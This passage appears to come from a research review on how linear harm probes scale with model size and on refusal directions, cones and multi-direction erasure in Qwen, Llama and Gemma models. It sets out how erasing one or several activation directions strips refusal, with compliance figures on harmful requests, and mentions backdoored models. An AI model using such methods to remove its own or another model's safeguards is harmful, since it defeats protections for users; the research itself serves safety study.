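The filters also introduced word cues that a probe could learn with enough labels. Wu and Wei rejected any pair whose harmful line contained a word such as "steal" or "hack", or whose harmless line contained a phrase such as "without getting caught". Any remaining line with "steal" should therefore be harmless, and any with "without getting caught" should be harmful.

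The test set also overlaps with the training set. The 522,671 pairs come from only 183,660 distinct original requests, so many requests must have produced several pairs. The split keeps the two lines of a pair together, but it can put pairs from the same original request in both sets.

### The two scaling laws

The first law gives the error that a probe reaches with the most labels:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

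Wu and Wei call $E(N)$ the floor, the error that a model approaches as the number of labels grows. $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $A$ is the floor at 1 billion parameters, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the floor falls with size. Each doubling of $N$ multiplies the floor by $2^{-\alpha}$.

They first fitted the law to CC++ on truth judgement in Qwen2.5, which gave $A = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.22$. For the smallest and largest models,

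$$E(0.5) = 0.15 \times 0.5^{-0.22} \approx 0.175, \qquad E(72) = 0.15 \times 72^{-0.22} \approx 0.059.$$

The measured errors were 0.18 and 0.056.

The second law describes how the error falls towards this floor as the number of labels $D$ grows:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}.$$

With no labels, the fraction equals 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As $D$ grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches the floor. The constant $B$ sets how many labels this takes. The error is halfway between 0.5 and the floor when $D = B/\sqrt{N}$, so larger models need fewer labels to reach that point.

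For truth judgement, $B$ is 3,400. With 128 labels, the law gives

$$E(7, 128) = 0.098 + 0.402 \times \frac{3400}{3400 + 128\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.46,$$

$$E(72, 128) = 0.059 + 0.441 \times \frac{3400}{3400 + 128\sqrt{72}} \approx 0.39.$$

So 128 labels barely improve on guessing at 7B, and at 72B they cover only a quarter of the distance to the floor. The law uses one value of $B$ for all sizes, which understates the contrast between these two models. Fitting a halfway point to each model separately would give errors of 0.48 at 7B and 0.35 at 72B.

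The team tested the first law by fitting it to the smallest models in a family and predicting the error of the next size up, across all six tasks and both probes. The prediction was within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% when they simply assumed that the next model would do no better than the last. The law is therefore useful, but neighbouring sizes are similar enough that a modest success rate is easy to get.

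### General harm and jailbreaks by size

The constants for harm differ a lot from those for truth. These are the fits for CC++ on Qwen2.5:

| Task | $A$ | $\alpha$ | Error multiplied by, per doubling | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 0.75 | 112 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.87 | 2,135 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 0.88 | 111 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 0.75 | 1,326 |
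| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 0.89 | 2,388 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 0.86 | 3,427 |

The next table applies the first law to each model size. It also lists how many labels each model needed to reach a given error, which Wu and Wei read off the measured curves.

| Model | General harm: fitted error | General harm: labels to reach 0.10 | Jailbreak: fitted error | Jailbreak: labels to reach 0.15 |
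|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.072 | 560,000 | 0.199 | Not reached |
| 1.5B | 0.046 | 7,100 | 0.158 | Not reached |
| 3B | 0.034 | 1,400 | 0.137 | 23,000 |
| 7B | 0.024 | 920 | 0.115 | 61,000 |
| 14B | 0.018 | 460 | 0.100 | 12,000 |
| 32B | 0.013 | 350 | 0.084 | 4,200 |
| 72B | 0.009 | 120 | 0.071 | 1,400 |

From 0.5B to 72B, the fitted error falls almost eightfold on general harm but less than threefold on jailbreaks. The error on requests inside jailbreaks at 72B is about the same as on plain requests at 0.5B. The jailbreak dataset reuses most of the general-harm requests, so the difference can't be due to the requests themselves. Part of it may come from the ciphers that hide the wording of one in five jailbreak requests, since many of these models may not be able to decode them.

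The fitted values at the bottom of the table are rough, because the largest gap between a measured error and the general-harm line is 0.012, more than the fitted error at 72B. On jailbreaks, the 7B model's error is 0.023 from the fitted line, and the model needed more labels than the 3B model to reach an error of 0.15.

Errors this low also make it unclear what the probe detects. A separate label check flagged 5.26% of the general-harm pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, and the team kept those pairs. If the flagged requests were no more harmful than the harmless ones, a perfect harm detector would rank them at random and have an error of about 0.026. The error at 72B is lower than that, even after adding the largest miss of 0.012. The probe therefore picks up either mild harm that the check missed or traces of how Claude wrote the harmful and harmless requests.

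Claude's writing probably doesn't cause the trend with size, though. The sycophancy dataset combines fixed sentence templates with facts from a database and contains no text by Claude, yet its error falls at the same rate as the error on general harm. The jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets contain requests by Claude, and their errors fall about half as fast. Claude's writing is more likely to make all the harm errors look somewhat too low.

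### A lower floor and fewer labels

In these laws, increasing model size lowers the floor and reduces the number of labels needed to cover a given share of the distance to it. The label counts in the table reflect both effects.

On general harm, the number of labels needed to reach an error of 0.10 falls from 560,000 at 0.5B to 120 at 72B, a factor of almost 4,700. According to the second law, only a factor of $\sqrt{72/0.5} = 12$ comes from the error approaching its floor faster. The rest comes from the floor being lower at 72B. An error of 0.10 is close to the lowest the 0.5B model can reach, where extra labels reduce the error very slowly, but it is well above the 72B model's floor, so far fewer labels are needed.

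An easier target, an error of 0.20, gives a better idea of the second effect. The 0.5B model needed 600 labels to reach it, and the 72B model needed at most 32. The ratio is at least about 19, which is much closer to 12.

Even the factor of 12 is uncertain for harm, because Wu and Wei chose the square root of $N$ to suit truth judgement. When they let the exponent vary, it was 0.32 for general harm rather than 0.5, which would reduce the factor to about 5.

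The second law also describes general harm poorly. It predicts that 128 labels bring the error down to 0.14 at 7B and 0.06 at 72B. Interpolating between the measured points gives about 0.19 and 0.10. The fit improves greatly with one more constant, the steepness $g$:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{B^g}{B^g + (D\sqrt{N})^g}.$$

For general harm, $g$ is 0.42 and $B$ becomes 53, and the typical gap between the law and the measurements shrinks from 0.040 to 0.012. A steepness below 1 means the first labels reduce the error quickly and later ones more slowly. At 7B, reaching an error of 0.20 takes 96 labels, 0.10 takes 920, and 0.05 takes 19,000.

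Many studies of harm probes use one or two hundred labels. With that many labels, the 72B model already has about half the error of the 7B model, but neither is near its minimum error. A size comparison with so few labels therefore combines differences in minimum error with differences in how quickly error falls as labels are added.

### One layer, more layers or a wider activation

CC++ uses more layers in deeper models, so its advantage in large models could come just from the extra layers. The last-token probe avoids this problem because it uses one layer at every model size. It is also closer to the single directions that researchers use for refusal and harmfulness.

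The last-token probe's error falls with model size in all 30 combinations of task and family, with $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 1.1. In 22 of the 30, it falls faster than CC++'s error. The improvement in reading harm therefore doesn't depend on combining layers.

Wu and Wei tabulate this probe's constants only for truth. In Qwen2.5, each doubling multiplies its truth error by 0.82, compared with 0.86 for CC++. With a million labels, CC++'s AUROC is 0.08 higher than the probe's at 0.5B but less than 0.005 higher at 32B and 72B. In the largest models, one token at one layer evidently contains nearly all the information about truth that CC++ can extract. If the same held for harm, larger models would differ from smaller ones in where the information lies as well as in how much there is, but truth results can't establish that.

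Some of the models differ in size but have the same number of layers. Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, for example, both have 28. In each of three such pairs, the larger model had lower last-token error on all six tasks, by about 40% on average. So the number of layers alone doesn't explain the trend.

Width is harder to rule out as a cause, because across all the models the width of the activations predicted the CC++ error almost as well as the number of parameters did. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B both have a width of 5,120, but to reach an error of 0.05 on general harm, CC++ needed 5,500 labels at 14B and 2,300 at 32B. That suggests width isn't the only cause, although CC++ also has 16 more layers to read at 32B.

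### How much the slope depends on the family

The CC++ error also falls with size in every combination of task and family, but at very different rates, with $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.63. Gemma-4 has an $\alpha$ of 0.34 on truth, the second highest of the five families, but only 0.04 on policy violation, so we can't assume that the families that improve fastest on truth also improve fastest on harm.

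Some slopes are uncertain because they come from families with few model sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the truth results of only two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, $\alpha$ ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, compared with 0.22 for all seven. The estimate settled once the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest. OLMo-3 covers only a 4.4-fold range with two models, and Ministral-3 covers only a 3.6-fold range with three.

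Training can also lower the error without a change in model size. For OLMo-3 7B, the last-token probe's error on truth fell from 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining to 0.105 at the end of the second. In the OLMo-3 models, each doubling of size multiplies the error by 0.82, so the same reduction would require a model about 3.6 times larger. If developers train their larger models longer or on better data, part of the apparent effect of size comes from training.

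Two mixture-of-experts models, one from Qwen3.5 and one from Gemma-4, had truth errors between those expected of a dense model with their active parameter count and a dense model with their total parameter count. The errors were closer to those expected from the total count. Nobody has yet repeated this test for harm.

### From base models to chat models

Wu and Wei used base models for all their harm results, so refusal training can't have produced the trend, but the trend also may not carry over to chat models. They probed the chat versions of Qwen2.5 at all seven sizes, but only for truth and with the last-token probe. Chat training lowered the probe's error at every size, by 13% to 40%, and barely changed the slope: $\alpha$ was 0.30 for the chat models and 0.27 for the base models.

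*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares how well probes separate harmful from safe prompts in base and chat models. It uses XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions, which share alarming words. For example, one question asks about killing a Python process and another about killing a person. The probes read the average activation over the last eight tokens of the bare prompt, and each test used a type of question left out of training. Tsatsos also tested the base models' probes on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

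| Model | Base model, XSTest AUROC | Chat model, XSTest AUROC | Base model, OR-Bench AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.899 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.948 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.951 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.948 | 0.840 |

Only the 14B and 32B models belong to the same line, and the general-harm law predicts that error should fall by 28% between them. In the base models, it falls by 32% on XSTest and 46% on OR-Bench, which supports the trend with prompts that Claude didn't write. In the chat models, the XSTest error doesn't fall.

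On OR-Bench, AUROC for chat models did rise with size, from 0.755 at 14B to 0.851 at 32B, when Tsatsos applied each base model's probe unchanged to its chat version. So the evidence for chat models is mixed even within one study. The XSTest figures average only eight overlapping tests, and the 32B models ran at reduced numerical precision, so a small difference between sizes could be noise.

The 14B chat model scores higher on XSTest than the 32B base model, so in this case chat training raised the score more than the larger size did.

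The better AUROC at 32B also didn't eliminate false alarms. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts at 14B and 29% at 32B, but the 7B maths model's probe also flagged 29%. Wang and colleagues' probes on chat models likewise failed on unfamiliar datasets at every size up to 72B.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, all of which reason in writing before they answer. Their probes predict whether the model's reply will be harmful. Probes trained on examples from each model's own replies had AUROCs of 0.968 at 4B, 0.957 at 8B, 0.972 at 14B and 0.958 at 32B. The uncertainty is about 0.01, so there is no visible trend with size.

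When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, Aegis, the probes did worse on larger models. AUROC fell from 0.875 at 4B to 0.789, 0.726 and 0.720 at the larger sizes. This conflicts with the idea that larger models are always easier to probe, but it doesn't directly contradict the general-harm law, because the probes are small neural networks rather than linear classifiers and they predict each model's behaviour. The labels therefore depend on refusal as well as harm, and they differ between models.

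*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports a probe for harmful replies that works "without degradation" in seven models from 7B to 31B. All seven AUROCs are at least 0.97, and five are perfect. These scores are too close to the maximum to tell whether harm is easier to detect in the larger models.

### Probe weights and the difference in means

Researchers usually erase a difference-in-means direction, while Wu and Wei measured the error of fitted probes. CC++ has separate weights for each layer, so it has no single direction to compare with a difference in means. The last-token probe has a single direction, but there are good reasons to expect it to differ from the difference in means.

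Suppose that harmful and harmless activations scatter around their averages in the same bell-shaped way. The best linear boundary then has the weights

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}),$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations vary along each direction. The boundary gives less weight to directions along which prompts vary a lot for other reasons. If the scatter is equal in all directions, $w$ points along the difference in means. Otherwise it generally doesn't.

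In another two-dimensional example, the difference in means is (2, 2), and the standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The best weights are proportional to (2/4, 2/1), or (0.5, 2), which is 31 degrees from the difference in means. The difference in means gives an AUROC of 0.90, and the best weights give 0.94.

A probe trained on few labels can't estimate the scatter well, and a strong penalty on large weights keeps its direction close to the difference in means. A probe trained on a million labels with a weaker penalty can make full use of the scatter. The probes with the lowest errors may therefore be those whose directions differ most from the difference in means.

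Measurements by Tsatsos fit this account. In four distilled models, which were fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts was rotated 30 to 35 degrees from its direction in the base model. If probes pointed along the difference in means and the scatter were equal in all directions, a base model's probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation available in the distilled model. The probes actually kept 88% to 98%, so part of the rotation is probably in directions to which the probe gives little weight. In chat versions, the difference in means rotated by 17 to 34 degrees, and the base model's probe kept more separation than predicted in some models and less in others.

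Angles between probe weights and other directions are hard to interpret for the same reason. When activations have thousands of dimensions and vary much more in some directions than in others, the best probe weights can be almost at right angles to the difference in means for the same prompts. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* reports that the weights of its probe for harmful replies have a cosine below 0.04 with the refusal direction in six of seven models. It concludes that the probe reads a part of the activation unrelated to refusal, but the low cosine alone doesn't establish this.

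Comparing two differences in means avoids this problem. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) makes this comparison for two kinds of harm in AI agents that use software tools. One is openly harmful content, and the other is an unsafe action that looks harmless by itself, such as making a payment when the user only asked for a review of an invoice. In a Qwen and a Llama model, the directions for the two kinds were nearly at right angles in most layers. Directions computed from two separate halves of the examples of one kind were much more alike, with cosines of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so noise doesn't explain the difference.

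The general-harm law therefore may not hold for unsafe actions by agents. It also doesn't show that the difference in means, the direction that researchers erase, improves at separating harmful requests as quickly as a fitted probe does when models get larger.

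## Whether refusal in larger models takes more than one direction

Erasing one direction in every model compares sizes fairly only if one direction captures refusal equally well in all of them. One direction is enough to control refusal in each of the thirteen models Arditi and colleagues studied, but other directions might also work, and refusal might depend on more than one dimension of the activation.

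Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations that average (4, 4) on harmful prompts and (0, 0) on harmless ones, and that it refuses only when both coordinates exceed 3. Erasing the diagonal direction (1, 1) moves the harmful average to (0, 0), where the model answers. Adding (4, 4) to a harmless prompt's activations makes the model refuse, so one direction is enough to turn refusal on or off.

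The direction (1, 2) also passes both tests, as does every other direction between the two axes. Erasing (1, 2) moves the harmful average to (1.6, −0.8), and adding enough of it pushes both coordinates above 3. The decision depends on two dimensions, because the model answers at (8, 0) and (0, 8) but refuses at (4, 4), halfway between them. No threshold on a single weighted sum could produce that pattern.

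If the model instead refuses when the two coordinates add up to more than 5, many directions still pass both tests, but refusal depends only on the sum, which is one dimension. So finding several working directions shows that the refusal direction isn't unique, but not that refusal is multi-dimensional.

### Directions found by optimisation

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. Their search starts from a random direction and adjusts it step by step towards three goals: erasing the direction should make the model answer harmful prompts, erasing it should barely change the model's replies to harmless prompts, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless prompts.

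Researchers compute a difference in means from the activations alone, then test whether the resulting direction affects the model's replies. Optimisation selects a direction for its effect on the replies, so it can find effective directions that no difference in mean activations between two sets of prompts would produce.

The team tested seven chat models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Erasing one optimised direction worked about as well as erasing the difference in means, and the two JailbreakBench scores differed by at most 2.3 points in every model. The table shows the four Qwen2.5 models. Its first column of results gives the average harmfulness score of the replies after erasure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

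| Model | Harmfulness score, difference in means erased | TruthfulQA loss, difference in means | TruthfulQA loss, optimised direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.2 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

In this family, erasing one direction works better in larger models, at least up to 14B. Part of the rise in scores may come from larger models being more capable, since the grader, StrongREJECT, gives higher scores to more useful answers.

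The TruthfulQA results contradict the trend in the thirteen older models, where the loss shrank with size in all five families. Here the loss from erasing the difference in means more than doubles between 3B and 14B, while the loss from erasing the optimised direction stays about the same. The loss evidently depends on the choice of refusal direction, so the earlier trend may not be a general effect of size.

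The search for a refusal direction among differences in means also nearly failed in Qwen2.5 7B, where only one combination of layer and token met the selection conditions from the thirteen-model study. If that combination had failed them too, the search would have found no refusal direction, even though the model has many.

### What a refusal cone is

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of working directions. They optimised several perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ together, so that every mixture of them with no negative weights would also control refusal:

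$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

This set is a refusal cone of dimension $N$. With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane, like the region between the axes in the first example. The team excluded negative weights because subtracting a vector that promotes refusal would make refusal less likely.

To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 random directions from it and erased each one separately. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The least effective directions get weaker as the cone gains dimensions, so it is only approximately true that every direction works. The basis vectors, which form the cone's edges, tend to fail first.

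That pattern could also arise if refusal depended on a single direction. Suppose refusal depends only on the activation's component along one direction $w$, and the cone's $N$ basis vectors are spaced evenly around $w$. Each basis vector then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $w$. If the activation has no other component within the cone, erasing one basis vector removes $1/N$ of the signal, which is half in a two-dimensional cone and a fifth in a five-dimensional one. If losing a fifth of the signal is enough to stop the model refusing, the model has a five-dimensional cone even though its refusal depends on only one direction.

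An experiment on Gemma-2 2B provides better evidence that the directions do different things, since different ones seem to work on different prompts. For each prompt, researchers tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one. When the number of tries was small, this worked better than sampling the same number of replies with one optimised direction erased.

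### Bigger cones in bigger Qwen models

Wollschläger and colleagues compared cones across the four Qwen2.5 sizes. As the cone gained dimensions, its weakest directions became less effective in all four models, but faster in the smaller ones. Larger models thus appear to support higher-dimensional cones.

The test erases one direction at a time, so a bigger cone means that more directions each work alone. The 14B model has more of these directions than the 1.5B model, but this is not evidence that refusal in larger models takes more than one direction.

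The team tentatively suggests that larger models have more room for distinct directions because their activations are wider, with 5,120 entries in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. Room alone can't be the limit, because 1,536 dimensions can already hold far more than five perpendicular vectors. Greater width might instead reduce interference between directions. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.026 at the smaller width and 0.014 at the larger, so erasing one disturbs the other less in the larger model. The optimiser also has over three times as many numbers to adjust per direction in the 14B model, which could help it find working directions whether or not refusal training created them.

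The comparison has other weaknesses. Erasing even a single optimised direction has less effect in the 1.5B model, so directions from its cones start from a lower score. The difference between model sizes also appears mainly in erasure. At every size, most directions from the cones caused refusal when added to harmless prompts.

Another measure gave a much lower dimension. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, optimised cones of directions for the margin between harmful and harmless activations. In all three of its models, the smallest margins within the cone were near zero by the third dimension, and it calls refusal across languages "effectively one-dimensional". This cone separates harmful prompts from harmless ones rather than changing the model's replies, so the result doesn't conflict with the earlier one, but the dimensions from the two measures aren't comparable across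 model sizes.

### Why right angles don't establish independence

If two unit vectors $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, erasing $v$ from an activation leaves its component along $r$ unchanged:

$$r^\top (x - v\,v^\top x) = r^\top x.$$

This holds at the layer where the erasure happens, but later layers receive a changed activation, so they may add a different amount along $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect when they optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference in means. Erasing either direction weakened the signal along the other in later layers. Erasing the perpendicular direction might therefore stop refusal partly by weakening the original one.

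So the team introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under study,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{erase } \mu}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{erase } \lambda}, \mu).$$

The researchers added a penalty for violating the criterion to their search and found several directions that nearly met it. Erasing any one of these directions worked better than erasing a random vector, though each new direction was less effective than the last. In Gemma-2 2B, erasing more of them together worked better, and erasing four or more worked better than erasing the difference in means. Erasing several differences in means from different layers brought no such improvement.

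The team concludes that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their results are good evidence against a unique direction, but less conclusive about how many dimensions refusal needs. If the threshold in the model that uses the sum of two coordinates were 3 instead of 5, erasing either coordinate would leave a sum of 4 and the model would still refuse, while erasing both would stop it. The added effect of erasing both looks like evidence for two mechanisms, but erasing the diagonal alone would also stop refusal.

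### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. Joad and colleagues studied three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. The directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete questions and for harmless questions with alarming words were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.06.

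Steering along any of these directions had nearly the same result. As the strength grew, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in similar proportions. The style of the replies differed. The direction for humanising requests produced replies about not being a person, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Some of this similarity comes from saturation. At the strength used in the main comparison, Gemma-2 9B refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts whichever direction the researchers added, which leaves little room for differences. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests was an exception and barely changed how often the model refused.

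Erasure separated the directions much more clearly. The table gives the percentage of previously refused harmful requests that each model no longer refused.

| Source of the erased direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions with alarming words | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
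| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Mixture of all eleven kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Most of the eleven directions can cause refusal, but few are necessary for it. A direction computed from a mixture of all the kinds of prompts still removes most refusals, probably because averaging cancels what is specific to each kind and keeps what they share. One direction is enough in these models if it comes from suitable prompts.

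The low figures also show how easily a poorly chosen direction can make refusal look robust. In the earlier study of thirteen models, Qwen 7B answered about three quarters of harmful requests after erasure. With Joad and colleagues' general safety direction, it answered only an eighth. They used different test prompts, but they also took the direction from one fixed layer and small sets of prompts.

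In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) likewise found a shared component. In Qwen3 4B, they computed separate directions for harmful requests, ambiguous questions and questions about things the model can't know. Steering along one also changed how often the model declined the other two kinds of prompt.

The reason for a refusal can affect how many directions control it. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define steering dimensionality as the number of directions beyond which each extra one adds little control. For refusals of harmful requests, this number was one in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.1 8B, although several distinct directions worked equally well. For refusals in general, which they studied using harmless questions, even five directions did not give full control.

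Their experiments are also relevant to Llama-2, whose safety instructions made refusal much harder to erase in the thirteen-model study. In Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.1 8B, a single direction was enough to control refusal even when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, so a written safety instruction doesn't always bring in a separate mechanism. But the directions for safety refusals didn't fully control refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything.

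*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that it takes more components to account for 80% of the variance in activations for wrongly refused harmless requests than for refused harmful ones. But prompts also vary in topic and wording, so the number of components doesn't show how many directions control refusal.

None of these comparisons includes a model above 9B. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70B or more. They think these models could have richer or more redundant circuits, which could separate directions that behave alike in smaller models.

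### Erasing several directions at once

Testing whether refusal takes more than one direction requires erasing several directions together and comparing the result with erasing the best single direction. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports this comparison for four sizes of Qwen3. The method fits a nonlinear classifier to activations from harmful and harmless requests, then ranks directions by how strongly the classifier's output changes along them. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

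| Model | Intact | One direction, difference in means | One direction, Winninger's method | Five directions, Winninger's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 19 |

One direction removes most refusals at 1.7B but few at 8B or 14B. Going from one direction to five adds 21 points at 1.7B, 40 at 4B and 53 at 8B. This growing gain is the most direct evidence that refusal takes more directions in larger models. But at 14B the gain is only 13 points, and the model still refuses most requests. Its refusals may depend on more than five directions, or the method may have picked the wrong ones. The 14B model also lost accuracy on MMLU, which Winninger could not explain.

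Much of the pattern could be specific to Qwen3. In the same study, erasing the difference in means led Qwen2.5 7B to answer 65% of harmful requests, compared with 7% for Qwen3 8B. This gap is almost as large as the one between Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, even though Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B are nearly the same size. In Wollschläger and colleagues' tests, one direction was also more effective in Qwen2.5 14B than in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. A direction taken from the prompt may also not capture refusals that form during Qwen3's written reasoning.

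Winninger also chose layers by how accurately the classifier separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but refusal may be easiest to control at a different layer. If these two layers are further apart in larger models, erasure would seem to work less well in those models for reasons unrelated to the number of directions.

Not all of the extra directions fit the definition of a refusal direction. In Qwen3 8B, adding the first direction to harmless prompts caused refusals. Adding the second caused refusals for some prompts but soon made the output incoherent, and adding the other three had little or no effect. Erasing the extra directions along with the first still helps to remove refusal.

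If refusal takes more directions in larger models, the cause could be their training data rather than their size. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo-2 1B and linked its concentrated refusal directions to training examples whose refusals begin in repetitive ways. More varied openings could spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to erase. If a developer trained its larger models on more varied refusals, removing refusal from those models would then require erasing more directions, even if size itself had no effect.

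### Random directions as a control

Winninger erased random directions to check whether erasing anything from a model's activations disrupts refusal. Qwen3 1.7B then answered 45% of harmful requests, up from 22%. In the 8B and 14B models, erasing up to ten random directions left the refusal rate unchanged.

A drop in refusal in a small model can therefore come from general damage as well as from erasing the direction being tested. Erasing the difference in means raised the 1.7B model's compliance rate by 60 points, from 20% to 80%. Erasing random directions raised it by up to 23 points, which leaves 37 that are more clearly specific to refusal. At 8B, erasing random directions produced no rise, so by this test the whole 7-point rise is specific to refusal. Subtracting the random-direction effect narrows the gap between the two models from 53 points to 30. The subtraction is a crude correction,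 but without it refusal looks easier to erase from the small model than it is, and the decline in the effect with size looks steeper.

The same doubt applies to the other small models. In Qwen1.5 0.5B, for example, erasing the base model's direction removed most refusals, but a model this small might also stop refusing after a change unrelated to refusal.

Erasing a random direction can be too weak a control for erasing a refusal direction. On average, a random direction in $d$ dimensions carries $1/d$ of an activation's squared length. In Qwen3 4B, whose activations have 2,560 entries, erasing one typically removes a component about 2% as long as the activation. A refusal direction may carry far more. A large model that withstands the erasure of a random direction might therefore not withstand a random change as large as the one caused by erasing the refusal direction.

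*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) controlled for this by removing the same amount from the activations along random directions as along the refusal direction. It studied a Gemma and a Qwen model with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. The random removals lowered refusal somewhat, but erasing the refusal direction lowered it more, from 95% to 48% in Gemma and from 96% to 70% in Qwen. Erasing three further directions instead lowered it to 27% in Gemma and 59% in Qwen, so refusal in these models didn't depend only on the refusal direction.

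### One-direction measurements in large models

If larger models have more directions that each work alone, erasing one is still a valid test of whether refusal can be removed. But the direction the search finds becomes more arbitrary, so its layer or its angle to the harmfulness direction could differ between a 7B and a 72B model even if both refuse in the same way.

The consequences are more serious if larger models keep refusing until several directions are erased together, because a test that erases only one direction could make their refusal look more robust than it is. Suppose requests about drugs lie at (4, 0) and requests about weapons at (0, 4), and the model refuses when either coordinate exceeds 1. Erasing the first coordinate leaves the weapons requests refused. Erasing the diagonal moves the two groups to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), where the model still refuses both. Erasing any one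 direction leaves at least one group refused, but erasing both coordinates stops all the refusals.

Erasing only one direction could overstate how much more robust refusal becomes as models grow. When Winninger's method erases one direction in Qwen3, the share of harmful requests answered is 53 points lower at 8B than at 1.7B. The difference shrinks to 21 points when the method erases five directions, so more than half of the apparent gain in robustness disappears.

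A low compliance score after erasing one direction in a 72B model could mean that refusal is hard to erase, that it is spread over several directions, or that the researcher chose a poor direction. To tell these apart, researchers would need to erase more directions until compliance stops rising, and compare each step with a random removal of equal size. Neither Winninger's comparison nor the cone study includes a model larger than 14B.

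## Whether more separable harm makes refusal easier to erase

Harm is easier to read in larger base models, and that might also help someone remove a large model's refusals. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, argue that it does, because larger models have wider activations. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Larger models have wider activations.
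2. Wider activations represent abstract concepts, such as emotion or safety, more linearly.
3. The more linear a concept is, the easier it is to find its direction and to steer or erase it.
4. So larger models are more exposed to attacks that steer or erase refusal.

The claim that larger models are wider is usually true, though there are exceptions. For example, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B have the same width. The claims about linearity and erasure are much less certain.

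### Emotion in narrow and wide models

Teo and colleagues' evidence on linearity uses emotion instead of harm because some of their small models have no safety-trained version. They ran short descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant events, such as getting a message from a crush or waiting for someone who never turns up, through Qwen 0.5B, GPT-XL, Qwen 7B and Llama-2 7B. They then plotted the last-layer activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most. The pleasant and unpleasant events formed separate clusters in the two 7B models, whose activations have more than 3,000 entries, and overlapped in the two narrower models.

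The team also trained linear probes on models of various widths and tested the probes on emotions left out of their training. The probes were clearly more accurate on models wider than about 2,000 than on narrower ones.

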